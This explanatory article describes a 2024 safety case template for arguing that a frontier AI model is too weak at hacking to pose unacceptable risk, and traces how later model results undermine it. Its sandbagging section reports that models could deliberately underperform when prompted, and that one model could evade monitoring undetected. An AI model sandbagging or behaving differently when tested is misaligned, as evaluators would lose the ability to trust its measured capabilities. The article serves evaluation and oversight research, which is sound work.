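# Arthur Goemans and the Cyber Inability Safety Case Template for Frontier AI

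## Who Arthur Goemans is and where the template came from

Arthur Goemans is an AI policy researcher with a background in European Union law. He is the first author of a November 2024 paper on how the developer of an AI model could argue that the model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. The argument takes the form of a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a given context. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, did not make this case for any real model. They wrote a template, a reusable argument with gaps that a developer fills with evidence about its own system. ("Frontier AI" is the field's term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day.)

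By 2024 the large AI companies were already testing new models for dangerous abilities, and they treated a poor score as a reason to go ahead with a release. They mostly didn't state the reasoning that led from a poor score to the conclusion that a model was safe to release. Goemans and his co-authors wanted to write that reasoning down so that other people could see which step they disagreed with. They called the result a proof of concept and warned that some of its claims could prove false, which would invalidate the conclusion.

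Seven people wrote the paper. Goemans, Marie Davidsen Buhl and Jonas Schuett listed their affiliation as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation then based in Oxford. They trained in law or in politics, philosophy and economics. Tomek Korbak, Jessica Wang, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving were at the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and is now called the AI Security Institute. To describe who attacks computer systems and how, the team relied mainly on a 2024 report from the American think tank RAND about protecting AI models from theft, along with advice from AISI.

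### Goemans's career

The main source for Goemans's career is *Arthur Goemans*, an undated profile from the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge, where he is an affiliated researcher. He has two law degrees from KU Leuven in Belgium, a master's in international relations from the College of Europe and a master's in public policy from Cambridge. He has held various roles at EU institutions, worked as an associate at the law firm Allen & Overy (now A&O Shearman) and spent a summer as a fellow at GovAI.

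The template could plausibly have come from that fellowship, though the profile gives no year for the fellowship. GovAI's fellows spend three months on a research project in AI governance, and many of them are new to the field. About 9,700 people applied in 2024 and 36 took part, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

When the Bennett School posted the profile, Goemans was a research fellow at RAND and an "incoming" research scholar at GovAI. It is unclear whether he took up the GovAI post. He is not among the eleven research scholars listed in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) as joining that year, and he was not among the staff and affiliates on its *Team* page in late November 2026. He may have joined and left before 2025, or gone elsewhere. No later post or publication of his is easy to find, so the public record of his views is essentially this one paper, which he wrote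 with six other people.

His co-authors are easier to trace. Schuett now publishes as Jonas Freund, so both names appear in the later literature. According to GovAI's *Jonas Freund* profile, he leads its risk management team. Buhl was first author on GovAI's earlier paper on safety cases, and according to GovAI's *Marie Buhl* profile, she was working on their use in AI governance when it was written. By November 2026, she too was missing from the team page.

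### Safety cases before AI

Unlike a test report, a safety case also gives the reasons for thinking that the results make the system safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) repeats a definition that safety engineers often cite from a British military standard. It requires the argument and its evidence to amount to a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. A change in either the application or the environment can invalidate the case, so engineers begin the document when development begins and keep revising it until the system goes out of service.

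A safety case regime also makes the company responsible for explaining why its own plant is safe, including against hazards that no rule anticipated. The regulator judges that explanation, rather than checking that the company has met each rule in a rulebook.

The formal use of safety cases began in Britain, and histories usually trace it to the licensing of nuclear sites under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that offshore operators submit safety cases, and regulations made this a legal duty in 1992. Goemans and colleagues found the method in use in other fields, including aviation, railways, software and autonomous vehicles, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* adds healthcare and high-rise buildings.

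### How the idea reached AI

AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases in 2024. In March, Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen published "Safety cases: How to justify the safety of advanced AI systems", which sorted the possible arguments into four types. In May, at a summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to assess the risks of their models. Safety cases fitted well with the commitments, though the commitments did not require them, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind expressed interest in the method. In August, AISI announced its own research on safety cases in a post by Irving.

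GovAI's first contribution was *Safety cases for frontier AI*, published in October, in which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argued that companies could use safety cases to regulate themselves and governments could build them into law. They also described how to produce a safety case and what would have to happen before one could substantially inform a decision. The template followed in November, as part of what GovAI describes as a collaboration with AISI.

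Before the template, papers had explained why AI safety cases were desirable, classified the arguments and in places sketched part of a case, but none had set out a full argument in detail or dealt with hacking at any length. Goemans and his co-authors thought safety research was not advanced enough to produce a complete safety case for a frontier model, covering every risk over the system's whole life. A template for one kind of risk and one kind of argument was feasible, and they hoped others would write more templates that could later be used to build a full case.

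AISI published further papers on safety cases in February 2025. GovAI appears to have turned to other topics. None of the publications it lists for 2025 has safety cases in its title, and its risk management work that year covered related questions, such as how an outside party could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Safety engineers have questioned how faithfully the AI field borrowed the method.

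### Why inability, and why hacking

The four types of argument that Clymer and colleagues distinguished are these:

- Inability: the system could not cause the harm even if it had no safeguards.
- Control: the system cannot cause the harm given the safeguards around it.
- Trustworthiness: the system may be able to cause the harm, but it consistently behaves well and so does not.
- Deference: AI advisers that have earned trust judge the system to be safe.

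Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models grew more powerful, and to rely on deference only for systems far more capable than those of 2024.

Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood of the four arguments. Developers were also already using it for the models of the time, whether or not they described it that way. An inability argument doesn't depend on safeguards, which can fail when users find ways around a model's refusals or when a thief copies the model and trains it to stop refusing. A sound argument still holds in these cases, provided the tests accounted for how an attacker could improve the model. But it no longer applies once a model can do the harmful thing. The developer then needs one of the other three arguments, and a template for inability offers little help with those.

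They chose hacking because the near-term risk was relatively well established and researchers already had a fairly developed picture of how attacks happen. The authors described the possibility that AI systems might become difficult to evaluate or control as more speculative.

Both choices made the exercise easier, which is reasonable for a proof of concept but limits what it can prove. If nobody could make an inability argument for hacking, there would be little hope for a trustworthiness argument about loss of control. But success with the easiest argument in a well-studied field is weak evidence that the method will work for the hard ones.

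The template is also limited to deployment decisions, meaning whether to release a finished model. Goemans and his co-authors expected that more capable systems would need safety cases earlier as well, such as before a training run begins or continues.

### The notation

Safety engineers usually draw their arguments as diagrams to show which parts depend on which. The template uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement about the world, such as "this model does not make attackers more dangerous". Evidence is whatever supports a claim directly, such as test scores, expert opinion, development logs or an outside review. In CAE, an argument is the step that connects a claim to the narrower claims or evidence beneath it. Claims near the top of the diagram tend to be too vague to prove, so each step down makes them more specific until evidence can settle them.

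A small example shows the parts at work. Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model gives attackers no dangerous help. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer first breaks it up. It lists the ways in which a model might help an attacker, say by finding flaws in software, writing malicious programs or composing deceptive emails, and makes a separate claim about each. This step is a decomposition. It works only if the list leaves out nothing important, and that assumption goes into the diagram as a side-claim, attached to the step that depends on it. (There is a second assumption, which Goemans and his co-authors put in a footnote: that several risks, each acceptable alone, do not add up to an unacceptable one.)

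The first item on the list, "the model is bad at finding software flaws", is still too general to check. The developer replaces it with a similar claim that it can check, such as "the model failed this set of flaw-finding exercises". This substitution has its own side-claim, that the exercises and test conditions resemble real-world flaw-finding. The evidence is the scores, perhaps with a report from an independent reviewer.

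The last element is the defeater, a stated reason why a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. Here one defeater is that the developer, eager to release its product, picked exercises it expected the model to fail. Writing this down shows a reviewer where the argument is vulnerable, though it doesn't resolve the concern. It also pressures the developer to respond, for instance by having outsiders choose the exercises.

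The main alternative to CAE is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which serves the same purpose but is more elaborate, with six kinds of element (goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications) and two kinds of connecting line. Goemans and his co-authors preferred CAE because its diagrams are simpler and their readers might never have seen a safety case. The choice mostly affects presentation. Assumptions, which have their own symbol in GSN, appear in the template as side-claims, and a developer could redraw the whole argument in GSN without changing its logic.

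Many of these ideas come from Robin Bloomfield, a British specialist in safety assurance. Decomposition and substitution are two of the standard steps that Bloomfield and Kateryna Netkachova catalogued in 2014. The idea of a template and the treatment of defeaters owe most to "Safety case templates for autonomous systems", which Bloomfield and four colleagues published in 2021. It covers machines with machine-learning components, chiefly self-driving vehicles, and Goemans and his co-authors say it influenced the structure of their paper. Bloomfield also gave them feedback on their paper.

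Goemans and his co-authors thought the older literature supplied a foundation but did not necessarily transfer well to frontier AI. A self-driving car has a defined job, and its engineers can list much of what might go wrong on a road. A general-purpose model can attempt almost anything its users ask, and its inner workings are opaque even to the people who built it. That makes it much harder to defend the side-claim about completeness, which is that the list of what might go wrong leaves out nothing important. Goemans and his co-authors suggested that coping with this uncertainty is perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

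## From the safety claim to the test tasks

The template arranges its claims in a tree with numbered levels, which narrows by level 5 to whether a particular set of hacking exercises is a fair test. Each claim's label starts with C and its level number, so C2.1 is the first claim on level 2. Labels for defeaters work the same way but start with D. A claim whose label ends in x, such as C3.x, is a side-claim, usually about completeness.

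### The top claim

Level 0 is the claim that a full safety case would have to establish, that the system as a whole poses no unacceptable risk. Level 1 divides this claim by type of danger. C1.1 is the claim that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk, and the claims next to it cover other dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI. Goemans and colleagues develop only C1.1 and include the others only to show where their argument would fit.

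The template does not define "unacceptable" numerically. A developer could instead claim that the chance of, say, a billion dollars of damage stays below some percentage. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which works through the template in detail, discusses a claim of that form. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because nobody could reliably estimate such percentages for frontier AI, and a number derived from test scores would look more rigorous than it was. They concede that their wording leaves much room for interpretation.

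They also assume that someone else has already weighed the model's benefits in deciding how much risk is acceptable. This keeps benefits out of the argument, so a developer can't use them to excuse a worrying test result. But two reviewers could accept every claim and piece of evidence below C1.1 and still disagree about C1.1 itself, because one of them tolerates more risk.

C1.1 also has a blank for how the developer will release the model. A developer that hosts a model and sells access to it can withdraw it later, but one that publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Goemans and colleagues therefore think a case for an open model may need more foresight about what could go wrong.

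### Conventional and novel attacks

Level 2 splits C1.1 into two claims. C2.1 covers conventional attacks, whose techniques are well understood and already in use. Under this claim, the system would not give attackers uplift in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. Uplift is help that lets an attacker perform at a higher tier, and a realistic setting includes the tools, extra training and computing power that attackers could plausibly add. C2.2 is the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, which would use speculative AI abilities in ways nobody yet knows.

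A developer can list the main conventional attacks and test whether its model helps with them, but it can't test for an attack that nobody has thought of. So for C2.2 it has to show that it would notice a new attack and react in time. To do this, it has to monitor both how people use the model and the wider threat landscape, probably with help from government agencies and specialist firms. It also needs a written protocol for revising the safety case when something new turns up, and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline quickly if the case is failing.

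Goemans and colleagues attach two defeaters and leave both unanswered, but they say that a full case would have to deal with them. D2.1 is that harm may come faster than anyone can notice and respond. D2.2 is that developers have strong incentives against shutting a model down or withdrawing it from the market.

Barrett and colleagues invented a more specific version of C2.2 to explore what an answer might involve. In it, the developer commits to detecting a new type of attack and taking the model offline within seven days. The reasoning is that no new type of attack in the past caused more than $1 billion in losses in the seven days after its detection. The developer has one day to detect the attack and one day to shut the model down, and revises the safety case in between.

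Barrett and colleagues deliberately made this schedule easy to criticize. Attackers work to stay hidden, and some have exploited a flaw for long periods before anyone noticed. Even if a drill shows that the shutdown procedure works, executives might not follow it when revenue is at stake. Barrett and colleagues also point to a circular problem. If some doubt remains about the monitoring, someone has to assess the risk it creates, but nobody can estimate the damage from an attack they can't yet describe.

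The emergency protocol is close to useless for an open model, and shutting down a hosted model may only delay misuse. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the best open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

In the near term, C2.1 probably matters more. Goemans and colleagues noted in 2024 that no release of a language model had yet led to a novel attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), judged it highly likely that AI would improve existing techniques over that period rather than create new kinds of threat.

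### What falls between the two categories

The side-claim C2.x is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack that matters. Goemans and colleagues offer no evidence for it because they regard the two categories as opposites and the claim as true by logic. But their definitions leave a gap. A conventional attack must be well understood and already observed, while a novel attack must combine speculative AI abilities with an unknown method. An attack that researchers have published in full and shown to work in a laboratory, but that no criminal has tried, fits neither definition. It isn't conventional, because nobody has observed it in use, and it isn't novel, because its method is known.

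A better repair would be to separate attacks that someone can describe well enough to test from attacks that nobody can. The laboratory attack would then fall under C2.1, and monitoring would have to cover only the attacks that can't be tested. Defining a novel attack as any attack that isn't conventional would make C2.x true by logic, but it would put the laboratory attack under C2.2, and the developer would wait for that attack to appear even though it could have tested for it.

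Scale is a more serious gap. A model could let a criminal aim a familiar attack at a thousand times as many victims without making the criminal more skilled or the attack new. C2.1 and C2.2 could then both be true while total damage rose past any acceptable level, so C1.1 would not follow from them. The NCSC judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), which Goemans and colleagues cite, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks within two years. Goemans and colleagues list larger and more frequent attacks as a subject for further research, along with AI systems that attack on their own.

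### Building a risk model

Under C2.1, the developer has to specify which attacks it is considering. It does this at Level 3 with risk models, each of which combines a threat actor, a way of causing harm and a target. The worked example is C3.1, which states that the system cannot uplift a technical non-expert in discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the owner never intended, such as reading private files. Critical national infrastructure means the assets a society needs to function, such as energy, water, transport, health care and telecommunications, as well as private assets with similar security.

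The threat actors come in seven tiers:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Budget and time for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | Someone with no technical, coding or security expertise, such as a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000; several weeks |
| Technical non-expert | Someone with some technical skill but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, such as a data analyst | Up to $1,000; several weeks |
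| Cybersecurity apprentice | Someone with 1–3 years of professional experience, a less-skilled hacker for hire or an opportunistic criminal | Up to $1,000; several weeks |
| Cybersecurity practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years of professional experience and a technical specialism | Up to $1,000; no time stated |
| Cybersecurity expert | No definition | None stated |
| Moderately resourced nation state | A state or commercial intrusion company with many specialists | Up to $1–10 million; several months |
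| Well-resourced nation state | A state with its own large-scale infrastructure and custom-built AI systems | Up to $10 million–$1 billion; years |

The technical non-expert and the apprentice have the same money, the same few weeks and access to the same commercial AI models. They differ in experience, so C3.1 is false if the model can substitute for roughly one to three years of work in cybersecurity.

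The tiers work less well higher up. The expert tier is undefined, and budgets jump from $1,000 below it to millions above it. A well-funded criminal gang would presumably belong in that tier. AISI has since filled part of this gap by grading its own test tasks on the four tiers from technical non-expert to expert, with an expert having ten or more years of experience. Since uplift means reaching a higher tier, no model could count as uplifting a well-resourced nation state, which is already in the top tier.

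C3.x is the claim that the developer chose the right risk models. The evidence for it is a risk analysis by outside authorities or their review of the developer's own analysis. Its defeater, D3.1, is that governments may keep some methods of attack secret for national security, so the developer may not know about them. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities. That might improve the choice of risk models, but the public would have to trust a judgement whose grounds they can't see.

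### The "easiest" rule

Goemans and colleagues name three ways of causing harm (exploiting vulnerabilities, targeted phishing and writing malware) and three kinds of target (soft targets, critical infrastructure and critical infrastructure with hardened defences). With seven tiers of attacker, these already make 63 risk models. The developer need not test them all, but it must test at least the "easiest" of those it considers unacceptable, meaning the ones that call for the least sophisticated abilities. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a summary that accompanied the paper, justifies this on the grounds that a system incapable of the easiest risky actions is very likely incapable of harder ones.

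This is fairly plausible for a model working alone. A system that can't find a simple flaw will probably miss a subtle one, though there are exceptions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard.

Uplift also depends on the person using the model. If a model suggests twenty possible flaws in a program and only one is real, a data analyst who can't tell which one it is gives up. An experienced hacker rules out the other nineteen in an afternoon and saves a week of work. A developer that tests the model only with novices would miss the uplift it gives experts.

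The NCSC's 2024 assessment described something close to this for the activities in C3.1, vulnerability research and the development of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The analysts expected both to keep relying on human expertise in the near term, so any limited uplift would highly likely go only to attackers who were already capable. But they also rated the likely gain in malware and exploits as moderate for less-skilled attackers, from a low base, and minimal for organised crime. In phishing, they expected the least skilled attackers to gain the most. The rule may suit phishing better than the risk model that Goemans and colleagues chose as their example.

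Results from later studies with human participants are also mixed. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial for AISI in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI models from 2025. On the easiest chain of attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. This supports the rule, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. The trial also focused on lower-skilled attackers, so it can't show how AI affects experts' performance.

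Results from two hacking competitions suggest the opposite. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that people with more expertise wrote better prompts and got better outcomes, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box compared 1,078 teams in its own competition, 120 of which used AI agents. The company found sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less-skilled ones.

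This evidence is too limited to reject the rule, but a developer shouldn't assume the rule holds. The developer could state as a separate side-claim that a model useless to novices is also useless to experts, and support that with evidence. Or the developer could test at least one risk model that involves a skilled attacker.

The example in C3.1 isn't obviously the easiest case, either. A small business is presumably easier to break into than a power grid, so a model might fail to help against the grid and still help people rob small businesses. The developer has to test for this only if it counts that harm as unacceptable, a judgement the template leaves to someone else at level 0.

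### Turning the risk model into exercises

A developer can't safely test whether a data analyst could use an AI model to attack a real water company. Level 4 therefore uses proxy tasks, which are safe to run and whose results should track the broader ability. For C3.1, these are two suites of capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, one for discovering vulnerabilities (C4.1) and one for exploiting them (C4.2). In a CTF exercise, the solver has to get a hidden string of characters, the flag, out of a practice system. A computer can grade the result because the string is either right or wrong. Designers can also make the exercises as hard as they like and can usually fit even a long, multi-step attack into the format.

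The tasks in the discovery suite range widely in difficulty. In the easiest, the model gets a short description of a known vulnerability and has to locate it in the code. Harder tasks involve vulnerabilities that existing software tools can already find, and the hardest involve complex new ones that those tools would miss. Goemans and colleagues suggest drawing some tasks from Cybench, an existing set of CTF exercises. The exploitation suite covers attacks on websites and operating systems.

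The developer has to show that the model scores below the pass mark on both suites. A poor result in discovery alone wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can skip discovery by using a vulnerability that is already public. The NCSC reported in 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its exploitation had shrunk to days.

C4.x is the claim that these exercises and pass marks are adequate. At level 5 it splits into C5.1, about the exercises, C5.2, about the pass marks, and C5.x, the assumption, made without evidence, that nothing else about the proxy tasks matters. For C5.1, the developer has to show that results on the exercises strongly indicate whether the model could help a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in real infrastructure. The developer could argue that the exercises resemble the steps of a real attack, or give other reasons to think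 they predict success.

Unlike real attacks, CTF exercises have nobody defending the system. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that tests should now include active defenders. Their absence does little harm to an inability argument, though, because it makes the exercise easier than a real attack. A model that fails the exercise would presumably fail against live defenders too. An exercise is dangerously misleading if it is harder than the real attack or leaves out a skill the attack depends on. For example, if many water companies still use default passwords, a model that fails every exercise about subtle software flaws could still help someone break into their systems.

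### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark should be set at the point where the model's help starts to make a practical difference to an attacker. To find it, evaluators need to know how people in each tier perform without AI. In an invented suite of 40 exercises, technical non-experts solve 6 on average and apprentices solve 18, both using only internet search. If non-experts with the model solve 18, it has lifted them a full tier and C3.1 is false. A cautious developer would set the mark lower, perhaps at 12, because the averages come from a limited number of people and real attackers may do better than volunteers.

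Goemans and colleagues consider experiments the ideal way to get these baselines, but they warn that people in a study may not have the motives or face the practical constraints of real attackers. In the RAND trial, for example, participants had eight hours for the harder challenges, whereas the template's non-expert has several weeks. Almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, with or without AI, so completion rates there could hardly distinguish one tier from another. If apprentices do badly for lack of time, the pass mark will be too low and a harmless model may fail the test. The more dangerous mistake occurs if non-experts give up early even with AI, because the model then looks weaker than it would in the hands of a determined criminal.

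The other source of evidence is expert opinion on how well each kind of attacker would do. This is cheaper, and evaluators already use it where measurements are missing. To find out how long its hacking tasks take a human expert, AISI timed people on just over a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. It says those estimates could be too high or too low. Even the measured times have limited use for setting a pass mark, since we can't tell from the hours an expert needs how many data analysts would succeed at all. Goemans and colleagues also suggest testing how well the forecasters can predict whether a model's results will carry over to new conditions. They accept that an inability case is less credible without reliable data from human experiments.

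D5.1 is the familiar worry that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly on. A checklist by Barrett and colleagues gives the example of a developer who notices that a chosen task is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one.

D5.2 is the concern that combined scores may not capture everything a model can do. In the invented suite, a model might help non-experts solve only 10 of the 40 exercises, below the cautious mark of 12. But if those 10 include every exercise on attacking websites, the model may already be dangerous to anyone who runs a website. Moderate skill at two stages of an attack can also combine into a greater ability than either score reflects. Goemans and colleagues propose having outsiders validate the tasks, or following a published standard for designing them. This answers D5.1 better than D5.2, because outside reviewers who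 see only the combined scores will miss the same problem. Publishing scores for each type of exercise would help more.

The paper gives no figures for the pass marks. AISI adds in its summary that confidence in the whole argument should fall as a model's scores approach them, because small errors in the tests or the marks then matter more. A score just under the mark and a score of zero both satisfy C4.1, but the first supports C1.1 much more weakly.

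## Running the tests, and what current models do to the argument

Once the developer has exercises and pass marks, it has to run the tests and show that the scores reflect what the model can really do. Levels 6 to 8 of the template cover this work.

### Three ways to run the exercises

Goemans and colleagues describe three set-ups for measuring a model. A developer may need more than one, and each gets its own claim (C6.1, C6.2 and so on).

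In a fully automated test, the model attempts the exercises alone and a computer grades the answers. The model usually runs inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools, read the results and continue over many steps. The test is easy to repeat, and it covers attackers who know enough to build such a scaffold instead of typing questions into a chat window. But it doesn't measure what a person could add. A model that gets stuck on a formatting error fails, even if a data analyst could have fixed the error in a minute.

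In an automated test with human oversight, an evaluator can step in with a hint, another prompt or a change to the scaffold. By varying the amount of help, evaluators can find the minimum the model needs to succeed. But the evaluator is probably a security specialist, whose hints might never occur to a novice such as a data analyst, so the test could overstate the danger from novices.

A human uplift experiment compares people who have the model with people who don't. It is the only set-up that measures uplift directly, but it is expensive, and volunteers may not perform like real attackers. In the paper's version, participants talk to the model through a chat window, so the experiment also leaves out attackers who run the model as an agent.

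Side-claim C6.x is that the chosen set-ups are adequate for the risk model, and its evidence is expert opinion. For the data analyst in C3.1, a developer would now probably need both an uplift experiment and an automated test, because people no longer have to build an agent to use one.

### What a score can prove

C7.1 is the claim that the model did not beat the apprentice baseline in a given set-up. The evidence is the scores, ideally with an independent review to catch mistakes in how the developer ran the test or read the results. C7.1 describes one test, so it can be true even if the broader claim above it is false.

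Suppose apprentices working without the model solve 16 of 40 exercises, which sets the pass mark at 40%. Technical non-experts using the model solve 12, or 30%. C7.1 is true because their score is below the pass mark. But 40 exercises are a small sample of the problems an attacker might meet, and another 40 would have produced a somewhat different score. If we treat the exercises as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the non-experts' success rate runs from about 18% to 45%. Their true rate could be above the apprentices' 40%, so the developer's result doesn't prove inability, even though it was reported correctly.

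The whole interval would fall below 40% if the non-experts solved no more than 9 of the 40 exercises, or if they scored the same 30% on about 100 exercises. Even this calculation favors the developer, because it treats the apprentices' 40% as exact when that figure also comes from a limited sample. The template has no rule for such cases because it treats each claim as either true or false.

### Whether the test drew out the model's full ability

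C7.x is the claim that the test drew out as much of the model's ability as the risk model requires. Researchers call drawing out this ability elicitation. At level 8 the claim splits into C8.1, that the evaluators tried hard enough, and C8.2, that the model did not underperform on purpose. C8.x, which is stated without evidence, is the further claim that nothing else could have hidden the model's ability.

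C8.1 fails if the evaluators put in less effort than the attacker foreseeably would. Goemans and colleagues call this "prosaic" underelicitation. More capable attackers call for more effort, so modest effort may be enough if the attacker is a novice. For the most capable attackers, evaluators should improve the prompts, tools and scaffold over many rounds, and fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task). They stop when the model no longer fails for incidental reasons and more work brings little improvement.

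This effort can change the result. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes how two weeks of concentrated work on one model's scaffold raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A gain of that size would lift the non-experts in the invented example from 30% to the pass mark.

Test results also depend on how much computing power a model can use. AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that it reads and writes) per exercise to keep results comparable over the years, and says that models can do more than they show under this limit. In longer simulated attacks it allows 100 million tokens, and performance would probably still improve with more. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's comparison of open and closed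 models.

Even the template's least skilled attackers have up to $1,000, enough for 11 such runs. A low score under the 2.5-million-token limit therefore wouldn't establish C8.1 for a novice, let alone a state. The attacker also needs only one success. If a model succeeds in one run out of ten and the runs are independent, 11 runs give a 69% chance of at least one success, though a real defender might notice the failures.

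To support C8.1, a developer can document its elicitation, have outsiders review the record and follow published guidelines. It can also watch public leaderboards and developer forums for new techniques. Two defeaters remain:

- D8.1: People who find a better technique may keep it secret.
- D8.2: Fine-tuning may fail to bring out an ability. A state might have better training examples than the evaluators, such as a private database of vulnerabilities, or the examples might show a method that doesn't suit the model.

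Goemans and colleagues suggest setting a cautious pass mark to allow for secret techniques and private data. That is sensible, but someone still has to estimate how much improvement an attacker could achieve in secret.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues treated it as hypothetical and thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Their main evidence for C8.2 is fine-tuning, in which evaluators train the model on examples of successful solutions. This should bring out any ability the model has been hiding. Fine-tuning also supports C8.1, because a model that still fails after this training is more likely to lack the skill than the right prompt.

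D8.3 is the possibility that a model becomes able to resist fine-tuning after a sudden, large jump in ability. Goemans and colleagues propose tracking how performance changes with model size and the computing power used in training. A smooth trend would be some evidence against such a jump.

Later findings make C8.2 harder to defend. AISI found that models could sandbag when told to, though it had not caught one doing so unprompted. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its GPT-6 Astra model could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The argument from smooth trends is also weaker, because AISI reported that two models from the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded its earlier trends for hacking ability. This doesn't show a similar jump in resistance to training, but it makes sudden change harder to dismiss.

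Goemans and colleagues also consider sandbagging less relevant to a safety case about misuse. They don't explain why, but they may assume that a model that hides its skill from evaluators would also hide it from criminals. That assumption fails if the model can tell a test from real use, and AISI says some models can.

### AISI's results from 2023 to 2026

In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks. By 2025 they completed 50% on average, and one model had solved some expert-level tasks for the first time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

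Separate exercises don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. A later version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for an early version holds for the version it releases.

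Those two networks were weakly defended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 at a median cost of $168. The budget of the template's novice would cover five runs at that price.

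The test was still easier than some real attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 100% on exercises in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but only 52% on evasion.

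### Why these scores are not the template's comparison

C3.1 depends on how non-experts using the model compare with apprentices working without it. AISI scores models working alone, on tasks graded by the experience a person would need. A score of 50% on apprentice-level tasks doesn't mean a model performs like an apprentice, because real apprentices might solve 30% of those tasks or 80%.

The word "apprentice" has also changed meaning. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses it for people with less than one year of experience, whereas the template uses it for those with one to three years. AISI's 2026 comparison of open and closed models returns to roughly the template's range. Readers who apply the template's definition to the 50% figure may overrate the models of 2025.

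A high solo score is still more informative than a low one, because a person might succeed by helping a low-scoring model where it got stuck, while a non-expert with a high-scoring model may need to do little more than start it and wait. Some obstacles remain, since The Last Ones begins with the attacker already inside the network and AISI told the model to attack. But a model that solves 73% of expert-level tasks would almost certainly exceed any realistic apprentice baseline on the template's exercises. The randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI came closer to the right comparison, but it used models from 2025.

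AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off and warned that the results don't reflect public use. This is the correct condition for an inability argument, because C2.1 is the claim that the model gives no uplift even without safeguards. The argument was easy to make for the best models of late 2023 and doubtful for those of 2025, and it fails for the strongest models of 2026.

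### From inability to safeguards

AISI anticipated this in 2024. It warned that confidence should fall as scores approach the pass mark, and wrote that more capable systems would need other arguments, such as that safeguards prevent misuse. It expected those arguments to still rely on some inability claims. For example, a developer that uses safeguards to stop criminals still has to show that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

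OpenAI made this change explicit in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. The *Safety overview* describes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI defines such a model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Such a model can't pass an inability test, so the case for releasing it depends on refusals, monitoring and stricter limits for high-risk accounts.

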